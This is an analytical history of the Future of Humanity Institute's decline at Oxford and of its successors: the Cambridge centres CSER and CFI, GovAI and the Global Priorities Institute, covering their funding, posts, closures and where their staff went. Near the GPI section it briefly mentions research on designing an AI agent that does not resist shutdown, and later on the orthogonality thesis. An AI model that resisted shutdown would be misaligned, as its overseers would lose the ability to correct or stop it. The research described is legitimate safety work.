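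In the forum discussion of Sandberg's history, one commenter asked why FHI had to manage its relations with Oxford at all, since it brought in money and prestige. Another was baffled by the question and thought FHI obviously got its prestige from Oxford. Both had a point, because FHI was famous among technologists and some politicians, while the Faculty cared more about its standing with other philosophers. An academic from another Oxford department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to have much regard for FHI.

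FHI also needed to hire faster than the Faculty did. Spending six months filling a post carefully is worthwhile if the new colleague will stay for forty years, because the delay is only about 1% of their time in the job. If the contract lasts two years, six months is a quarter of it. The Faculty's procedures suited long appointments, and FHI made almost none. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI once lost a new recruit because the Faculty was too slow.

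Jan Kulveit has a simple explanation for FHI's impatience. After Oxford failed to accept the money for his COVID-19 forecasts in time, he began to worry that universities would also be too slow for other risks that FHI studied. People who think a catastrophe may be close will see a six-month delay as more than an inconvenience. Ough's more complicated explanation links the impatience to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which counts every delay in settling the universe as a loss, but that paper puts safety far ahead of speed.

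Ough also writes that FHI had become larger than the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. He gives no figures, and FHI can hardly have had more academics, because Oxford's philosophy faculty is one of the largest in the world. But many of its philosophers also belong to colleges, which handle part of their employment, whereas FHI's staff relied on the Faculty's office for everything. The people who told Ough that FHI had outgrown its host may have meant that an institute of forty could take up more of the office's time than a larger number of ordinary philosophers.

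Sandberg has compared Oxford to a coral reef, full of holes where odd fish can hide. He wrote that FHI grew too big for its hole and had to enlarge it, "upsetting the neighbors". He thinks a growing organisation must expand its relationships as well as its staff. But FHI seems to have put more effort into its relationship with the Faculty when it had ten people than when it had forty.

### Warning signs and remedies

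FHI's staff foresaw the danger in 2019, when they held a brainstorming session on what might destroy the institute. They typed suggestions into a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some form of trouble with the administration, and some specifically predicted a hiring freeze. Another popular suggestion, with ten votes, was that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents and so had little influence. An FHI veteran who told Ough about the session said that the brainstorming document also seemed to have stayed private and had little influence.

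By then there were fairly plain signs of trouble with the university. Routine payments took hundreds of emails, and the university kept adding rules. The operations team that Tanya Singh joined in 2017 had broken up within months. Later signs were worse but came too late to be much use. FHI could hire only by special exception, and its staff did not hear the result of a review that might decide their future.

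The operations staff's hard work may have hidden the problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh says he left partly because FHI praised people for working absurdly long hours instead of fixing what made the hours necessary. As long as someone stayed up to finish the paperwork, the research went on, and Bostrom had little reason to change how he dealt with the Faculty. Flynn admires his former colleagues' sacrifices but says nobody should repeat them.

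Ó hÉigeartaigh's main remedy is a monthly meeting with the host's administrator. If each meeting lasts an hour, that takes twelve hours a year, probably less than the 308 emails took. He also advises an institute with unusual ideas to be easy to deal with in every other way. It should fill in the risk assessments, use the University's email, and argue only when a rule would change the research.

Sandberg recommends finding "friendly local translators", people who understand both the institute and its host and can tell each how the other will take a message. He also says the two need shared incentives that both recognise. FHI might have created these by offering the Faculty something it wanted, such as some teaching or a few posts in ordinary philosophy. It could also have asked a donor to pay for another administrator in the Faculty's own office. That would have dealt directly with the shortage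 both sides complained of, though the Faculty might have refused.

Carla Cremer thinks the trouble lay with the director. She told Ough that stubbornness, though a good quality in a philosopher, is a bad one in the head of an institute that has to survive in a political setting. If so, the remedy is to let someone else deal with the university, as FHI's own staff proposed, but this works only if that person has real authority. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Flynn both did much of this work at FHI, but neither could commit Bostrom to a compromise.

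Bostrom told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. He still had most of his staff, a willing donor and a bestselling book then, so he could probably have started again outside Oxford. The University's name had helped him greatly as an unknown postdoc in 2005, but by 2019 FHI was well known in its own right, and its tie to the University was hindering it more every year.

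## Making an institute permanent

Oxford could close FHI by letting the last contracts expire, because FHI taught no degree of its own and had no endowment to pay its staff. The two Cambridge centres began in a similar position. They have since gained master's courses and a shared institute, and CSER has gained an endowed professorship. But CSER still advertises its teaching and research posts as fixed-term.

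### One grant after another

After Tallinn's seed gift, CSER found two more early donors: Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York and had worked with Cambridge's development office. CSER announced that their money supported a year of workshops, lectures, grant writing and media work, but no researchers.

CSER received money for researchers in 2015. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records $2,744,668 for a three-year project under Price, starting that October. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV lists this project at £1.8m and two related ones at £0.8m and £0.3m. CSER grew from one researcher to eight within a year, according to its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016).

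The Templeton project ended in September 2018. The foundation's next grant to CSER, which *A Science of Global Risk* describes, began in December 2019, with Rees in charge. Anyone paid only from the first grant would have needed other funding for the fourteen months in between.

CSER received a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, which Trinity College set up to support research in Cambridge, and other donors matched it. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes, then the incoming executive director, thanked ten donors by name and wrote that CSER had gone from a "start-up" to an established part of the University. CSER depended less on any single donor than FHI, which got most of its money from two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the ten, had given just over $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*,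 so losing it would not have closed the centre. But the new funding covered only 2019 to 2024, after which CSER would have to raise money again.

### Ten years of core funding

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) had much longer to plan. Its first director, Price, writes in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that it opened in October 2016 with £10m over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. This was core funding for the whole centre rather than a single project. It came to £1m a year, though CFI also had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

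A long grant gives a centre time to develop a more lasting source of income before the grant ends. CFI launched a master's degree in AI ethics, which the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* calls the first in the UK. By November 2023 the course was entering its fourth year and drawing students from technology companies, city councils and the health service. CFI had also just started a second master's, on the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. The first course began four or five years after CFI opened, so a centre with a three-year grant would have run out of money before any students arrived.

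### Three centres in one institute

Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity on 21 November 2023. It brought together CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which both studies and develops AI systems. The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, one of the University's large divisions.

The University's stated reason was that judging a new technology requires some knowledge of history, politics, psychology and ethics as well as engineering. The Institute for Technology and Humanity describes itself more modestly as a home and "a useful umbrella structure" for centres that continue their own work.

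The launch announcement names no donor and gives no budget for the institute itself. The centres already had grants. Applicants for the institute's jobs send their questions to the School's personnel team, so the School handles at least some of the administration. The rest of the funding probably comes from grants, student fees and university money, but Cambridge does not seem to have published how much comes from each.

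FHI's troubles make the benefit of shared administration easy to see. In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity listed 53 people, including an institute manager and a coordinator for one of the master's courses. CSER, with about fourteen staff, could hardly afford a full set of administrators of its own.

Centres that share an institute also share control of it. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff*, its two co-directors are Stephen Cave, who leads CFI, and Anna Korhonen, who leads the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. Neither comes from CSER, so if the institute ever has to choose which centre gets a new post, CSER's director will have to persuade two colleagues who each lead another centre.

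In December 2024 the University of Cambridge's General Board proposed replacing the Bennett Institute for Public Policy with a full department (*Report of the General Board on the establishment of a Department*, Cambridge University Reporter, 2024). A department would normally have its own budget and a stronger claim to permanent posts. No similar proposal seems to have appeared for Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

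### What teaching changes

CSER began teaching its own master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, in October 2025. The one-year course covers AI, nuclear risks and geopolitics, pandemics, and disaster studies.

Each student gets at least 48 hours of seminars and ten hours of individual supervision, four for two essays and six for a dissertation, according to the University of Cambridge. With twenty students, staff would spend at least 248 hours on seminars and supervision, and would have forty essays and twenty dissertations to mark. They also have to choose the students, set the assessments and review the course.

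In return, the centre can offer income from student fees, which renews every year. If £10,000 of each student's fee reached CSER (an invented figure, because the real share depends on internal rules), twenty students would bring in £200,000 a year. A new assistant professor at Cambridge earns at least £47,389 and costs about £61,000 with payroll tax and pension, so the fees would pay for three. No single donor could end this income, although a drop in applications would reduce it.

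Offering a degree also helps a centre argue for posts. If the person who teaches the classes on pandemics leaves in January, someone has to take over because the students have already paid, whereas a university can leave a research post empty without breaking a promise to anyone. CSER therefore now has a weaker version of the advantage that ancient philosophy has in Bostrom's caricature.

A one-year taught course commits the University of Cambridge only briefly, because it could stop admitting students and finish teaching the last group within a year. A doctorate commits it for longer. Cambridge opened applications for a PhD in Global Risk and Resilience in September 2026, and a student who starts in October 2027 may need a supervisor until 2031.

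Teaching takes time from other work, and CSER's staff were already balancing academic and policy careers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reports that at its anniversary panel in 2021, Ó hÉigeartaigh asked how many of its researchers wanted to become professors and how many would rather work in government. A few manage both for a time. Alexandru Marcoci, the master's course director, has also been a policy fellow in the government's technology department since 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci*. But a centre that runs a degree has to hire people who like teaching, which rules out some good policy researchers.

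### Which posts will last

Most of the posts for running the new degree are also temporary. In *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024), the University of Cambridge sought two people to design and lead it, with funding for four years. It then offered three-year terms in *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) and *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026). An "unestablished" post is outside the University's list of permanent offices.

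| CSER post | Advertised or announced | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 2023 | Five years from July 2023 |
| Two assistant professors | September 2024 | Four years |
| Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk | About 2025 | Endowment |
| Assistant professor | December 2025 | Three years |
| Researcher, Evidence Exchange | April 2026 | Until July 2029 |
| Teaching associate | July 2026 | Three years from November 2026 |

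Most of this money runs out in 2028 or 2029. The adverts offer the posts for fixed periods "in the first instance", so Cambridge may extend them. It would be odd to let the teachers go while the course still has students, but Cambridge has not yet committed to keeping them. Some CFI staff have titles that permanent lecturers often hold, such as "University Assistant Professor", but this does not prove that their contracts are open-ended.

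A $1m grant from the Future of Life Institute, worth roughly £780,000 at the time, made the directorship possible. Spread over five years, it comes to £156,000 a year, more than the £108,000 or so that a professor now costs at Oxford. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became director in July 2023 but had left by March 2025, when S. M. Amadae replaced him.

Amadae is a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change and collective action. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Sonja Amadae* describes her as tenured at the University of Helsinki. It also gives her title as Professor of International and Global History, which suits Connelly better and may have come with the post. Nobody seems to have said publicly whether the rest of the five-year funding pays for her. If she can return to Helsinki, she has a job to fall back on, as Vivalt did while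 at GPI.

CSER's one clearly permanent post is the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. Carl Feinberg, who made his fortune in financial software, funded it with what the University of Cambridge calls "a multi-million-dollar endowment". A university invests an endowment and spends only part of the return. If it spent 4% of the endowment each year, about £2.7m would pay for a professor who costs £108,000 a year and leave the capital to fund the next one.

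Feinberg began discussing the gift with Connelly and Rees. The University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation* credits both CSER directors and the University's fundraisers in Britain and America. The talks therefore continued through a change of director. At FHI, a similar negotiation would probably have stopped during Bostrom's suspension in 2023.

Rees called the gift "a step towards" making CSER permanent, which seems right. An endowed professor can supervise doctoral students and lead grant applications for decades, but the endowment does not pay for colleagues. Amadae hopes other donors will match it.

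CSER's share of public money is small. The Evidence Exchange, the programme that pays for its 2026 research post, has £3.75m from the Economic and Social Research Council over three and a half years, according to Swansea University (2026). Seven universities take part in the programme, which another Cambridge centre leads. If they split the grant evenly, each would get about £150,000 a year, and CSER's part of Cambridge's share would be too small to keep a centre open.

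### After the Leverhulme grant

CFI's ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust ended in about October 2026, unless the Trust has extended it. Neither the Trust nor Cambridge seems to have announced replacement core funding.

The centre is still open. In May 2026 it had an executive director, an academic director and several teaching staff. In July, *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*, an entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities' national directory, listed the institute as active and offering both of CFI's master's degrees. But replacing £1m a year in full would take an endowment of £25m at a 4% return, or a hundred students at the hypothetical £10,000 each. CFI may need less, since it now has fewer set-up costs and need not support partners at other universities. It will probably rely on a mixture of fees and project grants, as CSER does, and have less money to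 spend as it likes.

CSER and CFI both look fairly safe for the next two years. CSER has the endowed chair, and Cambridge is taking applications for CSER's master's course that starts in October 2027, so the University must expect the centre to be teaching until at least the summer of 2028. Money for research on AI is much easier to find than it was in 2016, which should help CFI. After the next two years, CSER needs Cambridge to renew most of its posts, and CFI needs a new source of core funding. Good relations with the university are not enough to keep an institute open. GPI had much better relations with its Faculty than FHI did and still closed in 2025.

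### The charge of drift

An institute might survive by gradually becoming more like the rest of its university, even if nobody plans it. Suppose a centre proposes ten projects a year, five on human extinction and five on more familiar disasters such as floods. If funders accept one extinction project and three of the others, three quarters of the centre's work will be on familiar disasters. The people it hires for that work will write the next proposals, and fewer of those may be about extinction.

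After FHI closed, Ó hÉigeartaigh blamed Bostrom for its bad relations with Oxford. By Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that the Cambridge centres, CSER and CFI, had been bad for the world, and that readers should therefore not trust the judgement of someone who had helped to build them. If Habryka is right about the centres, an institute that learns to get along with its university may lose what made it valuable.

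Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed that the centres had done harm. He conceded that they were "quite different" from what he would have built, better in some ways and perhaps worse in others, and reminded Habryka how little authority he had had over them. He agreed that staying independent under pressure from a university is extremely hard, and credited Bostrom with correct decisions that he himself might have lacked the courage to stick to. He said he was not free to discuss the centres' record fully, so he did not defend their research in detail.

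Habryka later wrote that this reply, and private conversations with other people from FHI, had made him more sympathetic to the view that FHI had also been at fault. He did not withdraw what he had said about Cambridge, and he thought his worldview differed greatly from Ó hÉigeartaigh's.

CSER's language has become milder. The first Templeton project, in 2015, aimed to reduce the risk "of our species being wiped out by its own technological success". The second, in 2019, studied risks whose effects spread beyond individual regions or industries, a definition that would include a financial crisis. The degree and the new chair both have "global risk" in their names. Cambridge called the subject "Existential Risk Studies" when it first advertised for people to teach the degree, but the aims on its course page now refer to "global risk studies", with existential risk as one part.

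A milder name may make a course easier for a committee to approve without making its subject milder. CSER still describes its subject in job adverts as risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. In 2022 its researchers published papers on catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions, and in 2026 it helped to launch an open course on nuclear weapons, according to the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*.

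The work on climate change is the hardest to classify. Thousands of scientists already study the subject, and CSER's researchers once doubted that such a small group could add much. In *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, CSER sought someone to study environmental risks and "improve planetary health", which could describe a job in many other departments. But at the 2021 panel Rees argued for studying outcomes that most climate research neglects, such as scenarios that are perhaps less than 5% likely but could be twenty times worse. A 5% chance of twenty times the harm adds as much to the expected damage as a certain loss of ordinary size, and a centre that studied only those scenarios would not duplicate most other climate research.

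On the same panel, Ó hÉigeartaigh said he would ask how climate change makes the world more vulnerable to other disasters, such as wars, and that "how could climate change kill everyone" is the wrong question. Someone who expects advanced AI to be by far the largest danger will see this research as a distraction, however good it is. Cremer, who objects to studying each risk separately, would probably see it as progress.

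The evidence on CFI is mixed too. When the Leverhulme grant became public in 2015, the announcement on the Future of Life Institute's site focused on machines more intelligent than people. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists the value alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what people want, among the centre's first projects. By 2023 the University was publicising tools for ethical design and research on how technology affects users' wellbeing. But CFI had promised from the start to study short-term effects as well as long-term ones, and its first projects also included autonomous weapons and policy. The two centres jointly ran Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme on the future of AI. CFI seems mostly to have added subjects rather than dropped them, though the share of its work on the most extreme risks may still have fallen.

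It is also unclear which original purpose CSER is supposed to have drifted from. Tallinn recalled in 2021 that the three founders had wanted three different centres: one with close links to the British government, one that would make the topic more influential in the world, and one that would do deep academic research. Rees had long pressed Cambridge to take on large questions of policy. A centre that trains civil servants may therefore be what one founder wanted, even if it disappoints another.

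Habryka's worry is easier to defend as a prediction. Until now CSER has depended on many outside donors, and Cambridge has had limited power over what the centre studies. As fees and university posts replace donations, the University's opinion will count for more, and new lecturers will need to be able to teach a general course on disasters. The choice of the first Rees Feinberg Professor will be an early test, because whoever gets the chair may hold it for twenty years.

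## Moving out, closing and passing the work on

CSER and CFI became more like the rest of Cambridge, but FHI's largest team left Oxford. In 2021 that team, Allan Dafoe's programme on AI governance, became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an independent nonprofit. FHI closed in 2024 and GPI in 2025. By August 2025, anyone from either institute who wanted to continue the work had to do it elsewhere.

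### Leaving the university

A team that leaves a university needs another legal body to employ its members, hold its grants and sign its contracts. The members have to resign and sign new employment contracts, and foreign staff may need new visas. Funders have to agree to pay the new body, and money they have already given to the university may have to stay there.

Nobody seems to have published an account of how GovAI handled these steps. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as its "first full year as an independent organization", four years after it left Oxford. In the meantime, another charity probably employed the staff and held the money. This arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, lets a team leave a university before it can run its own payroll and accounts.

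GovAI kept close ties to FHI's people. Its executive director, Ben Garfinkel, was on FHI's governance team when it launched in 2017, and his chief of staff, Georg Arndt, had been a project manager at FHI. Toby Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh sit on GovAI's board.

By the end of 2025 GovAI had 40 full-time staff, up from about 30 a year earlier and as many as FHI had at its peak. It spent $11.9m (about £9m) that year, almost twice as much as in 2024. That was two thirds of the size of Open Philanthropy's 2018 gift to FHI, much of which FHI had been unable to spend after more than five years. Prices had risen since 2018, and money for work on AI was much easier to find. But GovAI, unlike FHI, could also make its own hiring decisions.

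GovAI's main training programme is a three-month fellowship in which each participant does a supervised research project. It received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before. The annual report gives the number of fellows as 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. If the higher figure is right, about one application in 220 succeeded. GovAI also supported 15 people in one-year posts as research scholars, the title FHI had given its own trainees.

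In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London to be nearer to officials and companies. It ran its first fellowship in Washington that October and planned to open an office there in 2026. A team inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy would have found it very hard to move to London and expand to Washington in this way.

### What GovAI gave up

When GovAI left the University, it lost the University's name, which mattered less by 2021 than in 2005. It also lost its own access to doctoral students, and while its three-month fellows can learn the field and meet people in it, they cannot write a thesis.

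GovAI also had to replace the University's administrators. It names eleven new operations staff for 2025, including two hiring specialists and a general counsel, while its research team grew from 11 to 17 that year. Some of the new staff run the office and the fellowships, so they don't all serve those 17 researchers. GovAI still has paperwork after leaving Oxford and now pays for all of it, but its director can hire more people when the work piles up, which nobody at FHI could do for the Faculty's office.

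GovAI's subjects have also changed since it became independent. In December 2025 Luca Righetti, one of its researchers, estimated how much AI could raise the risk of a single attacker deliberately starting an epidemic. He concluded that the yearly chance might rise from 0.15% to 1% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. FHI's biosecurity team could have written the same report. But ten days later GovAI published something any technology think tank might have produced, a comparison of the costs of building a data centre in America and in the United Arab Emirates, which came out about the same.

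Critics of the Cambridge centres blame the university for this kind of broadening. GovAI is not part of a university, but it wants to be useful to governments and AI companies, which ask about data centres and jobs as well as catastrophes. It also advises AI companies on their safety policies, and some of its former fellows and scholars work for these companies. A university might have kept it more distant from them.

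### The end of the Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. The history of the institute on its closing page gives no reason for the closure, and its directors, the University and its funders do not seem to have given one publicly either.

The few known facts don't clearly show a cause. GPI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had kept funding it for several years. It recommended £2,065,000 for operational costs, probably in February 2023, and later added two grants worth £2,395,000. Nobody has said whether Open Philanthropy offered more after that, or whether GPI asked.

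The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was also still planning research eight months before it closed. Its *Philosophy Research Agenda*, marked as version 1, came out in November 2024. People who expect their institute to close don't usually write a new agenda unless they want somebody else to carry it out, and GPI's closing page does offer its agendas to other researchers. MacAskill, one of the founders, had meanwhile found a more urgent subject. In *Nonprofits*, he describes Forethought, his newer organisation, as working on the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. If other people at GPI also found that subject more urgent, that may have weakened the institute, but this is a guess.

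GPI had done what a conventional institute should do. Its staff published in leading philosophy journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. It held 20 academic workshops and two memorial lecture series, one in philosophy and one in economics. Its predoctoral programme in economics placed 14 people at universities including Stanford, Chicago and MIT. It had also begun to work on AI. Elliott Thornley, for example, asked how to design an artificial agent that pursues goals competently but does not resist shutdown.

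This matters for the advice that an institute with odd ideas should otherwise behave like a normal part of the university. Ough, writing before GPI closed, cited GPI as proof that a comparable institute could survive the Faculty's bureaucracy. GPI lasted seven years and FHI nearly nineteen. Two cases are too few to show that conventional institutes close sooner, and GPI could still hire when FHI could not. But publishing in the right journals did not give GPI a permanent budget, and a faculty that respects an institute's work may still have no money for its posts when the grants end.

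GPI's conventional academic habits, such as publishing in economics journals, probably helped its researchers more than they helped the institute. An economist with papers in those journals can apply to any economics department, and Eva Vivalt already had a post in Toronto. FHI's generalists had fewer places to go because few departments advertise posts for people who work across many fields.

### Where the people went

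| Person | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | FHI's AI governance team | Executive director of GovAI |
| Jade Leung | FHI's AI governance team | The Prime Minister's AI adviser; chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute |
| Toby Ord | Philosopher at FHI | AI Governance Initiative, Oxford Martin School |
| Anders Sandberg | FHI from 2006 | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Stockholm |
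| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety at FHI | Co-founder of a start-up that is trying to build safe AI |
| Jan Leike | AI safety at FHI | Led alignment research at OpenAI, then joined Anthropic |
| Katja Grace | Surveyed AI experts with FHI researchers | AI Impacts, which gathers expert forecasts about AI |
| William MacAskill | Co-founder of GPI | Forethought |

Most of these people work on AI. Leike helped invent a method that AI companies now use widely, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Some alumni had left for government much earlier. Sandberg counts Jason Matheny, who later founded CSET at Georgetown, among FHI's former members.

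When Oxford closed FHI, it predicted that researchers elsewhere in the university would continue the work. In AI, they largely have. The Oxford Martin School, which provided FHI's first funding, now houses an AI Governance Initiative. In autumn 2025 the Initiative took on seven doctoral students in technical AI governance and two postdocs, one from mathematics and one from computer science, according to its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). It also opened a second office in the School, and one of its fellows taught a new course on AI safety in the engineering department.

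The Initiative therefore has doctoral students, which GovAI gave up. The two groups also share people and research interests. Ord works for the Initiative and sits on GovAI's board, and a programme specialist at GovAI helps the Initiative with strategy. Researchers from both have surveyed experts on when an AI system should count as too dangerous. FHI had tried to do everything within one faculty. Now GovAI, as a charity, hires quickly and speaks to governments, while the Initiative trains doctoral students within a university. Nobody seems to have planned this division, but it suits both sides better than FHI's arrangement did.

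Work on digital minds was harder to sustain. Robert Long led FHI's programme on the subject. In 2023 he and Patrick Butlin, with many co-authors, published a method for assessing AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness. Butlin then joined GPI's staff, and in 2024 he, Long and others published a paper arguing that people should take the welfare of AI systems seriously. When GPI closed too, researchers on the subject had lost two Oxford institutes in sixteen months. The work survived because the same few people continued it.

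Some of GPI's activities moved to the Uehiro Oxford Institute. The institute's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) includes the Parfit Memorial Lecture, which still aims to interest philosophers in global priorities. GPI's outside economists had never left their own universities, so they could continue their work.

Fewer successors work on FHI's broadest questions than on its other subjects. At FHI, Sandberg had been working out what a civilisation could achieve in the very long run within the limits of physics, and he took this work to Stockholm. No group of FHI's size has macrostrategy as its main subject. An AI company or a ministry can hire someone to test AI systems, but it has little use for someone who looks for subjects that everyone has overlooked.

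### How to judge an institute

Papers are the easiest part of an institute's work to count. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI listed 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. If Bostrom and three researchers had written all the journal papers in those 21 months, each would have produced nearly six a year. That rate is so high that the list may include papers by associates, or papers that the staff had mostly written before they arrived. Bostrom had also shown before 2005 that he did not need an institute to have ideas of this kind.

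GPI's list has the same problem, but GPI staff marked who wrote what. The listed papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, two of the most prestigious journals in economics, all came from affiliates with posts elsewhere. These economists might well have written them without GPI.

Citation counts add little, because they count all attention equally, including from people who misunderstand the work. The best-known result of the Martin School's technology programme is that computers might take over 47% of jobs, a claim Sandberg calls both widely cited and misunderstood.

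Concepts may be a better measure of an institute like FHI, which wanted to give people new ways to think. A good example is the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories each know how to make a dangerous virus, and any of them could publish the method. Publishing would do harm, and each laboratory independently has a 90% chance of realising this. The chance that all ten realise it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes, even though they all mean well and usually judge correctly. Someone who understands this will want the laboratories to agree on a rule before any of them acts.

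FHI's researchers worked out that idea, but the credit for others is harder to divide. One example is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a harmful one. Sandberg says that in such cases FHI formalised discussions the small AI safety community was already having. He also admits that FHI was often not the only early group in a field, and that many of its outside associates did "the lion's share" of the building.

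FHI and its successors can also count the people they trained among their achievements. About 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. But only one applicant in 220 wins a place, and people who can do that would often have found such jobs without the fellowship. GovAI has enough applicants to compare its fellows with those it only just rejected, as FHI planned to do with its scholars. It has now built a database of its alumni's careers, which would supply the fellows' half of that comparison.

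Policy influence is even harder to trace. Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* to the United Nations General Assembly in 2021. The same year, FHI researchers helped write a report on how Britain could withstand extreme risks, and a minister praised it. But the pandemic would have made governments more interested in such work whoever wrote it, and a quotation in a speech doesn't show that the government did anything differently.

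The usual measures of influence don't show whether it did good or harm. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and went on to found OpenAI with several others. If the book helped persuade them that superintelligence was possible, people may credit or blame Bostrom depending on whether they think OpenAI made AI safer or started a dangerous race.

### What would have happened without it

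None of these measures can show what FHI achieved, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose researchers took a new risk seriously in 2014 because of FHI, and would otherwise have done so in 2018. FHI's contribution would then be four extra years of work, however many papers and alumni it had. The same papers would be worth far more if nobody else would ever have noticed the risk.

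FHI probably gave the field of AI risk some years of preparation that it would not otherwise have had. AI progress would have drawn attention to the subject sooner or later, but FHI had technical safety researchers about a decade before ChatGPT made it familiar to the public in late 2022, and Dafoe published a research agenda for AI governance in 2018. The value of those extra years depends on whether they led governments and companies to do anything better, and there is little evidence about that.

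The hiring freeze provides a crude test of whether the field needed FHI. After 2020 FHI shrank, while by Sandberg's account AI governance grew from a small team into a network of institutes around the world. By then the field could clearly grow without FHI. But this is little evidence about the years before 2015, when hardly anybody else was ready to do the work and the field may have needed FHI badly.

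### Can closing count as success?

Sandberg gives two reasons not to see FHI's closure as simply a failure. FHI avoided outliving its purpose and using money that newer groups could use better, as organisations can. It also left many successors, which in biological terms would make it very fit. Ord took a similar view at the staff's wake in an Oxford pub, saying that the institute had lasted far longer than its initial three years and that its offspring were alive and well.

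The biological comparison is a weaker argument than it seems. An organism is fit if it has many descendants, whether or not they do any good, and Sandberg concedes that many of FHI's descendants are unlike it or have different goals. He also writes that FHI "could have achieved far more than it did". Its end could still have been well timed, but only if other people could take over the work it left undone, and whether they could varied by subject.

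FHI deliberately gave up the ethics of human enhancement once the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. That fits Sandberg's picture of an institute that starts a subject, sees it established and moves on. AI governance fits less well. The subject was thriving in 2021, but the team left because of the Faculty's restrictions, not because anyone had decided it was time to let the subject go. The departure still turned out well. The closure interrupted the work on digital minds and Sandberg's study of the far future, which had only just begun when FHI ran out of staff.

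CSER, GPI and GovAI all began while FHI was open, so it did not have to close to have successors. If it could have kept producing an organisation like these every few years, staying open would have been much better. By 2024 it probably couldn't, because it had lost most of its researchers and could not freely hire more. Closing it then may have done little harm, but only because most of the loss had already happened. FHI's record supports the idea that an institute should pass subjects on, but it does not show that FHI closed at the right time.

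### Can anyone copy FHI?

An unnamed colleague of Sandberg's thinks FHI's people and culture made it what it was. The colleague sees no "cookie-cutter template" for another FHI and expects that a manager who copied only its structure would fail. The colleague thinks FHI could still help others indirectly, because it proved that such an institute can exist and its way of thinking has spread to other groups.

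The successors are consistent with this. People from FHI helped to create a centre at Cambridge, an institute in the same Oxford faculty (GPI) and a nonprofit now based in London (GovAI), and none of these works the way FHI did. But that doesn't show that a deliberate copy would fail, because their founders mostly didn't want one. GPI's founders wanted economists and philosophers who could publish in good journals, and GovAI has built a separate team to manage its staff, which FHI never had.

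The colleague's claim would also be hard to disprove, because anyone could say that a copy failed for lack of the right people or succeeded because it had found them. The claim would be more useful if the colleague specified which people and habits mattered. Any director can easily adopt some of FHI's habits, such as holding few planning meetings, hiring people who are curious about other subjects, and keeping whiteboards in the middle of the office.

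The conditions of 2005 are harder to reproduce. Hardly any academics studied human extinction then, so a small group could find important questions that nobody had tried to answer. The same people starting today would find hundreds of researchers already working on AI risk, many with more money and better access to AI systems. Sandberg advises anyone starting another FHI to ask first which topics matter most. A group that wants to do what FHI did should also choose a topic that most academics still consider eccentric.
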